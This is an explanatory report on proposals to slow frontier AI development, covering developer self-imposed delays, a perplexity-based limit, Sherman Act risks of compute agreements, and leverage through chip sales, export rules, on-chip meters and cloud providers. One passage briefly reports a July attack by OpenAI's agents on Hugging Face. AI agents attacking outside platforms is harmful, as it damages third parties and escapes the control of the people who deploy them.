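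In the second step, Amodei suggested that developers could agree to limit their training compute, the kind of training runs they carry out, or their use of AI to improve AI. They could also agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer continued. He acknowledged that some of this would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

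He also conceded that limits on inputs might be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The newspaper objects to his use of the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for a speed limit on self-improving AI, because satellites could count the missiles that SALT capped, but outsiders have no way to measure self-improvement. The objection is weaker for compute, because a developer can record how much it uses, though outsiders would still need to see those records.

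The second essay, published on 30 November, turned to legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the essay's proposals. Developers would have to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally, submit to independent tests, and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block models it judged unsafe. Developers would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. None of these proposals would cap compute or share it out.

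AI Futures Project, which proposed the minimum compute shares, welcomed the essay but found it too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. On this view, even if American developers fully kept an agreement among themselves, the slowdown would be too short.

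### Delays that developers imposed on themselves

Anthropic has put a version of the waiting period into practice. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it does not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. If a developer trained such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about 12% of the interval, and Amodei's proposed legal minimum would take up between half and three-quarters. Older models could continue the research in the meantime. The rule resembles AI Futures Project's nine-month delay but is milder, and it does not limit the number of operations.

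Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

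Outsiders can confirm very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The one useful piece of evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, which already said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect the model from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this sceptical author believes the company moved something. There is no comparable evidence for the 14-day rule, and Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

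The delay does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The harm to Anthropic's competitive position may be larger. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

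Holland & Knight connect OpenAI's summer pause with the July attack by its agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, and say that the company paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) instead says that OpenAI found its new model, Astra, to be extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. It adds that the testers then told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released the model anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has said that the company might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. This clause protects OpenAI from being the only developer to hold back, but it also means that one developer's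 breach could lead another to loosen its own rules.

Embedded evaluators are the most promising source of better evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An outsider with this kind of access could presumably also check when a training run started and how many chips it used. But the blogger Zvi writes that the evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

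An evaluator's findings also need consequences. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that those officials have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator in an AI company can report a breach, but someone else has to penalize it, which a chip supplier could in principle do.

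### A limit on prediction instead of compute

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common limit of another kind. He would measure models by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The usual calculation takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each of the *N* tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

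OpenAI scored its models on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of their training data. Lower scores are better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics consistently at about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability that a model gave the correct token was about 37% at a score of 0.99 and 47% at 0.76.

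Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he leaves open what the milestone would be, how developers would measure it and who would verify it. He also does not specify a figure for the limit or a starting date.

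Better algorithms let developers train more capable models within a compute cap, but the improvement still shows in the models' perplexity scores. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason. The same perplexity limit would also apply to every developer, so a council would not have to divide a total amount of compute among them.

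However, the score covers only pretraining. Zvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from training after pretraining and from reasoning. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Scores also depend on how a company splits text into tokens and what data it uses, so rivals' scores are hard to compare. OpenAI could not just share its test with the others, because a developer that had the code could train on it. A supplier also cannot observe a customer's perplexity, though it can count the chips it delivers.

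OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea and linked it to the accord's promise of common standards. That suggests a way to add limits to the accord, which now has none.

| Arrangement | Sets a total | Divides it | Who checks | Cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord and its December dates | No | No | Auditors that each company hires | None stated |
| Frontier Model Forum's role | No | No | Companies want standards for auditors | None stated |
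| Amodei's September proposal | Suggests compute as a subject | No | Embedded evaluators | Would need regulation |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day rule | No | No | Mostly Anthropic | None stated |
| OpenAI's summer pause | No | No | Mostly OpenAI | None stated |
| Pachocki's proposal | One ceiling for every model, with no figure yet | Not needed | Unspecified | Unspecified |

### Why an agreed limit may be illegal

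If the forum recommended a total for training compute and how to share it out, its members would need to worry about the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Section 1 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A company convicted under it can be fined up to $100 million, and an executive can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Customers or rivals harmed by the agreement can sue for three times their losses.

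The Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints, and it has two ways of deciding which ones are unreasonable. Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se. Courts condemn these without examining their effects, so the prosecutor only has to prove that the agreement existed. They include agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets, and agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output.

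Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff first shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The companies may then show that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can answer that they could have achieved the same benefit with a milder restriction.

Holland & Knight think a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, because competitors would be agreeing to limit the quantity, quality or speed of what they produce. If the court saw the agreement as nothing more than a restriction of output, even a compelling safety argument would be unlikely to justify it. The Supreme Court has twice rejected arguments of this kind. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In *Superior Court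 Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people had refused new cases until the city paid them more, arguing that better pay would mean a better defence.

The engineers' case also creates a problem under the rule of reason. The court held that a defence must concern the effect on competition, and that companies may not argue that competition itself is harmful. A developer could not defend the limit just by arguing that racing might cause a catastrophe, although this is the whole reason for the limit. It would need a narrower argument, for example that customers buy more AI services when they can trust that the models are safe.

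Developers could reply that compute is an input, and that what they sell is the use of their models. If a limit on capabilities compute moved chips to external inference, customers would at first get more service and probably lower prices. Courts also tend to reserve per se treatment for agreements whose effects they know well, and a compute limit would be new to them. But developers compete largely by making better models, and slowing that down harms customers even if the current models get cheaper. There is a precedent for treating such a slowdown as a harm. In 1969 the American government sued the large carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

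An agreement on total training compute and each company's fixed share of it would therefore be at serious risk of being found unlawful under either test. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise is much easier to defend, but it would not limit training compute.

### When advice becomes an agreement

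Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. If independent experts publish a number and each developer decides by itself to follow it, there is no agreement, and similar behaviour alone does not break the law.

The same features that might make advice work might also lead a court to call it an agreement. If a council collected and published developers' conditional offers to limit their training compute, a prosecutor would present those offers as the terms of a deal.

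A court may find an illegal combination even if its members never signed a promise to cut output, as the Supreme Court did in *American Column & Lumber* (1921). An association of hardwood producers had collected detailed reports on its members' production, stocks and prices, and its statistician had repeatedly warned them against producing too much. An association of developers that exchanged compute accounts and urged its members to train less would look rather similar. Accounts that an independent body published for everyone would be easier to defend.

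A supplier that sets its terms entirely on its own faces less antitrust risk. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), courts have generally let a company announce the conditions on which it will sell and refuse customers who do not meet them, unless it is trying to create or maintain a monopoly. That exception could apply to a dominant supplier such as Nvidia.

The legal danger is greater when a supplier carries assurances from one customer to another, an arrangement lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The retailer Toys "R" Us pressed toy makers to stop selling certain toys to discount warehouse clubs. The toy makers were reluctant to give up those sales alone, so the retailer assured each one that the others would go along. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the finding that this amounted to an agreement among the toy makers themselves. A chip supplier would be doing much the same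 if it assured Alder that Birch would accept the same ceiling.

Google's position is more awkward because it both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. A contract in which Anthropic promised Google to train less would be an agreement between rivals from the start.

### Ways to get protection

Trump's signature on the accord does not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that government officials had known about it and approved. The Supreme Court held that the companies could have gained immunity only through the formal procedure Congress had laid down.

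The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to research ventures covered by the act, and companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement are liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. This would help with joint safety research. But the act excludes agreements that restrict a member's own research outside the venture, with a narrow exception for protecting trade secrets, so it does not cover a ceiling on each developer's training compute.

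Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers much stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those that take part a defence against antitrust cases. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, but Congress exempted section 708 from the expiry date, so it remains in force even when other parts lapse. The procedure has several steps:

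1. The President, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes.
2. Officials hold meetings with the companies, normally in public, and keep a record.
3. The sponsoring agency certifies that the agreement is necessary.
4. The Attorney General, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), finds that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose.
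5. The agreement then lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it.

The government has used section 708 of the Defense Production Act to secure tankers and cargo ships for the military and, in 2020, to coordinate medical supplies for the pandemic. Those agreements aimed to increase supplies or distribute them better. An agreement to train less would be a new use. However, the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a government worried about AI cyberattacks could argue that the act covers such an agreement.

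This route would suit a council with resource holders on it. Nvidia and the cloud companies could join the same agreement as the developers and commit in the plan to stop supplying anyone who exceeded the limit. In an emergency, section 708 also gives a company a defence if carrying out the plan makes it break a contract, which would matter to a supplier with firm obligations to its customers. However, no developer would have to join, and the government would have to want the limit. Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's first essay, according to The New Indian Express.

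Guidance from the enforcement agencies is easier to get but gives less protection. A group of developers can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. A favourable answer does not bind states or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. In 2014 the agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement could cover reports of AI accidents, but approving shares of a compute budget would go much further. In December 2024 the department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

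Congress could remove most of the doubt by passing an exemption. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's September request as a waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Congress granted a narrower exemption in 2015, which let companies share information about cyber threats but not use this as cover for fixing prices or dividing markets. A waiver for compute would have to permit the joint limit itself. Alternatively, Congress could impose the limit, as it would with the thresholds in Amodei's second essay. Companies would then not need to agree with each other, but the limit would be a legal requirement instead of a recommendation.

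American immunity would not apply in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment", and it can apply to American companies whose agreement affects the European market. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Article 101 exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. Developers could argue that safer progress qualifies, but they would have to prove that their agreement meets each condition.

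### Who would gain from a limit

Such agreements are suspect under antitrust law partly because companies have often given public-spirited reasons for keeping out competitors. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Critics say this is happening in AI. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". After the second essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said that large developers with armies of lawyers would write the rules and shut others out.

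*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes the same charge and adds one about the evaluators. It says that METR gets part of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. These ties give smaller companies a reason to want a say in who checks compliance with a limit, though they don't show that the evaluations are wrong.

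According to Lawfare, Amodei replies that regulation should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. In his September essay, he acknowledges the accusation of regulatory capture and says that Anthropic has supported regulation despite it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks that the company's leaders are sincere in their fears. That may well be true, but their proposals could still protect the company.

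An agreed limit would also burden the incumbents. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* describes Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing capacity as a powerful incentive against any pause.

How much a compute limit would protect incumbents depends mostly on how the council divided it. Amodei's exemption helps companies that stay small, but not a newcomer that wants to catch up. In the earlier example, shares based on past use gave Cedar only 10 units, although it had chips for 30. A ceiling that applied only above 30 units would let Cedar use all its chips, but the council would have to take the extra 20 units from Alder and Birch or raise the total.

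## Chips as leverage: what a supplier can control before and after a sale

Alder might accept its 70 units more readily if exceeding them meant losing its supply of new chips. A chip seller could threaten to cut off that supply without any legal power over Alder, but it has much less control over the chips Alder already owns.

### Quotas, priority and terms of sale

The simplest way to limit a developer through its supply is a quota, a cap on the number of chips a seller will deliver to one buyer. To set one, the seller must convert Alder's share of training compute into hardware. At the chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 70 units would occupy about 55,000 chips for a year. But Alder also needs chips to serve its customers. The seller could deliver only 55,000 chips, which would restrict Alder's business, or deliver more and rely on Alder's compute accounts to show how it used the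 rest.

A milder method is to sell chips first to developers that keep to the limit. This works only while buyers have to wait for chips, as they did in August 2026, when cloud companies were expanding their data centres faster than chip supply was growing, according to Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site.

The seller's contract could also require Alder to report its large training runs, stay within its share, and not resell or lend chips to a developer outside the limit. The resale condition matters because most chips belong to other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. A developer that one seller refused could approach the owners of the other chips. If Alder broke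 the contract, the seller could sue or refuse the next order, but it could not switch off the chips already delivered.

None of these methods limits the world's total compute. To do that, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes quotas on chip production, along with licences for buyers and a registry that follows each chip from the factory. The paper argues that the regime needs technical controls, tracking and legal rules together, and would fail if any one were missing. A single seller could cut its own production without a law, but its rivals could then sell more. If the sellers agreed to cut production together, they would risk an antitrust case much like the one the developers face.

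### Access in return for oversight

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using access to chips as a reward for accepting oversight. Only companies that joined a government scheme for frontier AI could accumulate the newest chips in large numbers. Members would at first give notice of large training runs, and the scheme could grow to include risk assessments, audits of data centres and approval before release.

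He argues that companies would accept some paperwork to get the newest chips, because a frontier training run needs a huge concentration of them and they are in short supply. A company that stayed outside the scheme would struggle to train a frontier model in secret. The burden on everyone else would be small, because only five to ten companies in the world can afford such runs, and each carries out one or two a year. The chip supply is also easier to monitor than nuclear materials, because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.

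Belfield proposes later extending the condition to countries through a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation. The agreement would start with a registry and a unique number for every chip, then add random audits. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and concedes that the case for them weakens if developers learn to train frontier models with less compute or on scattered machines.

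In this proposal, governments impose the condition, so it applies to every seller. Nvidia could impose the same condition on its own, and could require buyers to stay within a compute limit as well as accept oversight. But a developer that disliked the terms could go to another seller.

### What a refusal to sell leaves running

The chips in a developer's data centres are a stock, and new deliveries are a flow that adds to it. A seller controls only the flow. Suppose a developer planned to multiply its capacity by *g* every year and every seller refused to supply it for *t* years. If its old chips kept working, it would have

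capacity as a fraction of the plan = 1 / *g*ᵗ

Refusing to sell new chips hurts fast-growing developers most. A developer that planned to grow its capacity 2.5 times in a year, but could buy no new chips, would keep what it had and end the year with 40% of the capacity it had planned. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

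| Planned growth per year | Capacity after one year's refusal | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 67% of plan | 44% |
| 2.5 times | 40% | 16% |
| 4 times, as at OpenAI | 25% | 6% |

The effect also comes late. In its estimate of the chips in operation, Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes into use about three months after its sale. With that delay, the developer that planned to grow 2.5 times would stay on plan for the first three months and finish the year with about half its planned capacity. Over the year, it could perform about three-quarters of its planned operations. In the repeated game, the supplier's threatened penalty took full effect as soon as the supplier learned of the cheating. A refusal to sell chips would start to slow a cheater only months later, so it would do little to deter a developer that expected the race to end soon.

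A supplier cannot enforce a cap below present use just by refusing to sell more chips. In the earlier example, three developers used 180 units last year and the council wanted them to use 120. Without new chips, they could still use 180. Their existing chips would take a long time to wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a chip's life at several years, and in a fleet that has quadrupled in each of the past two years, about 94% of the capacity is less than two years old.

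The existing stock of chips is very large. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40% utilisation, these chips could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, enough for more than 70 of the 90-day runs described in the first section. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. If sellers stopped supplying it with more chips, OpenAI could still nearly double the compute it uses to improve capabilities by no longer serving users, though it would lose most of its revenue.

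To get a developer to use less compute for training than it does now, a seller would have to offer new chips next year in return. The developer would have to use those chips mainly to serve customers, so the seller would in effect be offering revenue growth in exchange for slower research. A company that expected superintelligence within two years might refuse.

Limiting deliveries has one advantage over limiting use, because chips that nobody has made or installed can't be switched to training if an agreement fails. AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave a great deal of compute in place for purposes other than capabilities work. If the agreement collapsed, developers could put all of it into training at once, and progress might become very fast.

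### Where else a developer could buy

The calculation assumed that every seller refused, but no single company controls the whole supply. Nvidia's share depends on the measure used. Huxiu gives it about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, while Marketplace's *Nvidia’s leadership shakeup could cost the company’s chip dominance* (2026) puts it at 70% to 90% and falling. Epoch AI's estimates, cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*, give Nvidia 62.5% and Google 25.4% of the computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026. Market figures based on sales may leave out the many chips that Google keeps for its own data centres.

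Nvidia's share of future supply seems to be lower still. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*, the bank JPMorgan found that Nvidia had 39% of the leading developers' agreements for future computing, down from more than 80% between 2023 and 2025. Suppose a developer planned to grow its capacity 2.5 times, with 39% of the additions coming from Nvidia. If Nvidia alone refused to deliver, the developer would still reach about 77% of its planned capacity. If Nvidia had been due to supply 80% of the additions, the developer would reach 52%. Nvidia has therefore lost much of the leverage it had two years ago, at least over developers that have already spread their orders among suppliers.

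Switching has also become easier for at least one developer, which told JPMorgan that the time it needed to get models running on AMD's chips had fallen from between six and 12 months to three days because AI models now did the engineering. But AMD could not quickly replace Nvidia for everyone, since its whole data-centre business earned only $8.5 billion in the three months to September, compared with Nvidia's $89 billion in the three months to July.

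Nvidia has less leverage over Google than over any other developer. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google's fleet had the computing power of about 5 million H100s. Its own TPU chips accounted for almost 4 million of that. In 2026 Google began selling TPUs to outside customers, including Anthropic. Amazon rents out its own Trainium chips, and OpenAI has designed a chip called Jalapeno with Broadcom. A limit that only Nvidia enforced would most restrict companies without their own chips, and Google would gain ground on them.

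Most of these alternatives still depend on the same few manufacturers. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and supplies its rivals too. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. SK Hynix is Nvidia's main supplier of this memory, and Samsung agreed in March to work with AMD on the next generation. Specialist firms package the processor and memory together. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that this concentration makes new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold.

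A refusal by TSMC would therefore be much harder to get around than one by Nvidia. But TSMC's customers are mostly chip designers, and it may not know which developer will use a given Nvidia chip. To restrict one developer, it would need the chip designers to pass the restriction on. Without their help, it could only reduce supply for everyone, including hospitals and car makers that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

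### Chinese chips and smuggled chips

Refusing to sell chips, or threatening to, gives buyers a reason to look harder for another supplier. They were already looking because of price. Nvidia's top chips cost about $30,000 each, and Huxiu puts the company's profit margin at 75%. Since a new chip takes years to design and manufacture, the threat would probably work best the first time.

China is the main test of what happens when buyers lose their supplier. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since. By early 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Epoch AI attributes this to a pause in official Nvidia exports after the United States restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

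Huawei's rise shows that buyers will switch suppliers when they have no choice, but not that Huawei has made up for the missing chips. Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute fell to just over 5% by the end of 2025, and their chips may perform worse in practice than their rated speed suggests. It's also unclear how much of Huawei's progress the controls caused, because China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022.

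*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites one assessment that China is generations behind in important parts of chipmaking and another that its newest chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both could be right, because China could have good designs but lack the factories to make them in large numbers. The paper also describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very lenient ones let the rival keep evading them. A private seller would face a similar choice about how strictly to restrict its customers.

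Smuggling is a smaller source. Epoch AI cites an estimate, with significant uncertainty, that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024, and says reports point to at least tens of thousands of chips in 2025. It doubts that smugglers can supply the millions of chips China would need to come much closer to the big American companies. But a compute limit can fail even if that gap stays the same. If all 100,000 chips had been H100s and one developer had gathered them in a single place, it could have done the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from the first section. Barnett argues more generally that even if most chips are easy to track, the rest may be enough for a large secret run.

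An American supplier that wants to enforce a limit therefore has little control over Chinese developers. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. This is longer than the present American lead, because Chinese companies would have nothing newer to copy. The estimate is a small group's judgement, but it gives a rough idea of how long American chip sellers could halt American developers before Chinese ones caught up. The group adds that the United States could speed up again if China was about to take the lead. Sellers enforcing a limit would then come under heavy pressure to drop it.

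### Rationing chips by country

The US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 is the closest any government has come to rationing chips by total quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls in the Commerce Department, wrote it as an export rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners could buy the chips almost freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none.

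Each country in between had a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Small orders did not count towards the quota, and companies that met security requirements could get approval for data centres outside it.

The quotas limited each country's total chip imports, and the American government set them according to how much it trusted the country. They did not divide a country's chips among its developers. They also did not cover chips sold within the United States, where the leading developers do most of their work.

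The framework never operated. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with most of it, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would hold back American innovation, burden companies with paperwork and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule formally stayed in force until 19 November 2026, although many accounts call the May 2025 announcement a rescission. The quotas therefore provide no evidence about whether rationing by total would have worked, but they show how quickly a new administration can abandon it when affected countries and companies object.

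In the meantime, BIS relied on its other export controls. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China or another restricted country, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent American chips outside China. JPMorgan noted their growing use of data centres in Southeast Asia, and the share of Nvidia's revenue from customers with Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% after the controls began.

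The rule that replaced the framework in November 2026 targets this gap. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will give a company from a restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times the compute needed to train DeepSeek-V3.

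Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chip factories and packaging firms need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips if the designer is not on an approved or authorised list. This requirement applies at the manufacturing bottleneck, where a refusal is hardest to avoid. The published summaries of the new rule describe restrictions based on who will use the chips, with no total for any country.

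The rule applies to chips even after they are sold. A foreign data centre that already has them must get permission if it later starts to provide the restricted access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An exporter that sells without a licence must warn the buyer about this requirement. It must also obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, and if the centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before going ahead. Operators that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence or face export restrictions themselves.

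A private seller could copy much of this into its contracts, including the warning, the records and the treatment of silence as a bad sign, but not the penalty. Export control is legal authority, and companies obey it because the government can punish them or cut them off from American technology. That authority covers transfers abroad, and it doesn't let BIS decide how many chips Nvidia delivers to a data centre in Texas. Even the strongest existing control over chips would therefore not enforce a limit among American developers at home.

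### Controls inside the chip

A supplier could keep more control after a sale if the chip itself enforced the terms. Ansari reviewed 20 proposed ways of governing AI hardware and rated how close each was to working. None of the measures he rates as ready now, such as billing records, electricity readings, inspections and export controls, is built into the chip. The table gives his ratings for the main proposals that involve the chip.

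| Control | Rating | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a chip's location by timing its replies | Near-term | Secure hardware on the H100 that could send the replies | A network of several dozen trusted servers |
| Proof of what a chip is computing | Needs research and development | Security features for single chips | Support for the large clusters used in training |
| A meter that limits operations | Needs research and development | Counters on the H100 | Protection against tampering, and a limit |
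| An off-switch that needs regular licences | Needs research and development | Detailed circuit designs | A tested chip |
| Joint approval of a training run by several parties | Speculative | The concept | A prototype and rules for who holds the keys |
| Limits on fast links between chips | Speculative | Fast links within groups of chips | Chips that restrict links outside the group |

A meter would be the most useful control for limiting training compute. In one design, each chip holds an allowance that falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives a new licence with a valid digital signature. A supplier could then give Alder licences only for its share of operations. Because the chips Alder had already installed would also need new licences to keep running, the supplier could enforce a cap below Alder's present use. The meter would still have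 to distinguish training from serving customers, or the limit would apply to both.

The design spreads 10,000 security blocks across the chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters for finding faults, so the owner can reach them through the firmware. In a related scheme, a chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance once its licence expired. Intel has already used a similar commercial model, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

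The main problem is time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and another four years before enough chips have them. If the leading chip companies had started at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread between about 2032 and 2035, later than any of the AI Futures Project members' median forecasts for the full automation of software engineering. The second stage might take less than four years, because at recent growth rates, chips shipped in the last two years make up most of the world's compute. But a limit that slowed chip sales would also slow the replacement of unmetered chips.

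The security would not have to be perfect. Ansari thinks companies would mostly attack the software, for example by altering firmware or disguising one kind of work as another, and that existing techniques can in principle stop much of this. A state could open up individual chips and alter their circuits, but doing so to thousands would be impractical. A flaw hidden in the design or at the factory would be more dangerous, since every chip in the production run would have it.

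Buyers may object more to the off-switch than to the meter. Whoever issues the licences could shut down data centres that other people own, and Ansari expects many countries to find that unacceptable. Companies would also worry about a supplier having that power. If only Nvidia built such a switch into its chips, customers that could use AMD's or Google's instead would have a strong reason to do so.

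## Cloud capacity as leverage: a service that can be measured and withdrawn

A company that rents out chips can already cut off a customer's access to them, while off-switches inside chips may be years away. A cloud operator could in principle enforce a limit below Alder's present use, because it can withdraw access to chips Alder is using today. A chip seller that wants to punish Alder can only withhold future deliveries.

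*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea in detail. It describes cloud operators as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, similar to banks that check their customers for signs of money laundering. An operator can protect models from theft, keep records, verify customers' claims and restrict customers that break the rules. The paper mostly assumes that governments set these rules, but it notes that operators could also add safety conditions to their own terms of service and enforce them without a government. A council's recommended limit could be one of those conditions.

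### Applying a developer's share

Suppose Alder rents all its chips from one operator, and a council gives it 70 units (7 × 10²⁶ FLOP) of capabilities compute for the year.

The operator would first have to find out which accounts belong to Alder, which might rent chips through subsidiaries or a reseller. Heim and colleagues suggest copying the closer checks that banks make on risky customers, such as tracing who ultimately owns a company. Very few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so an operator could investigate each of them thoroughly.

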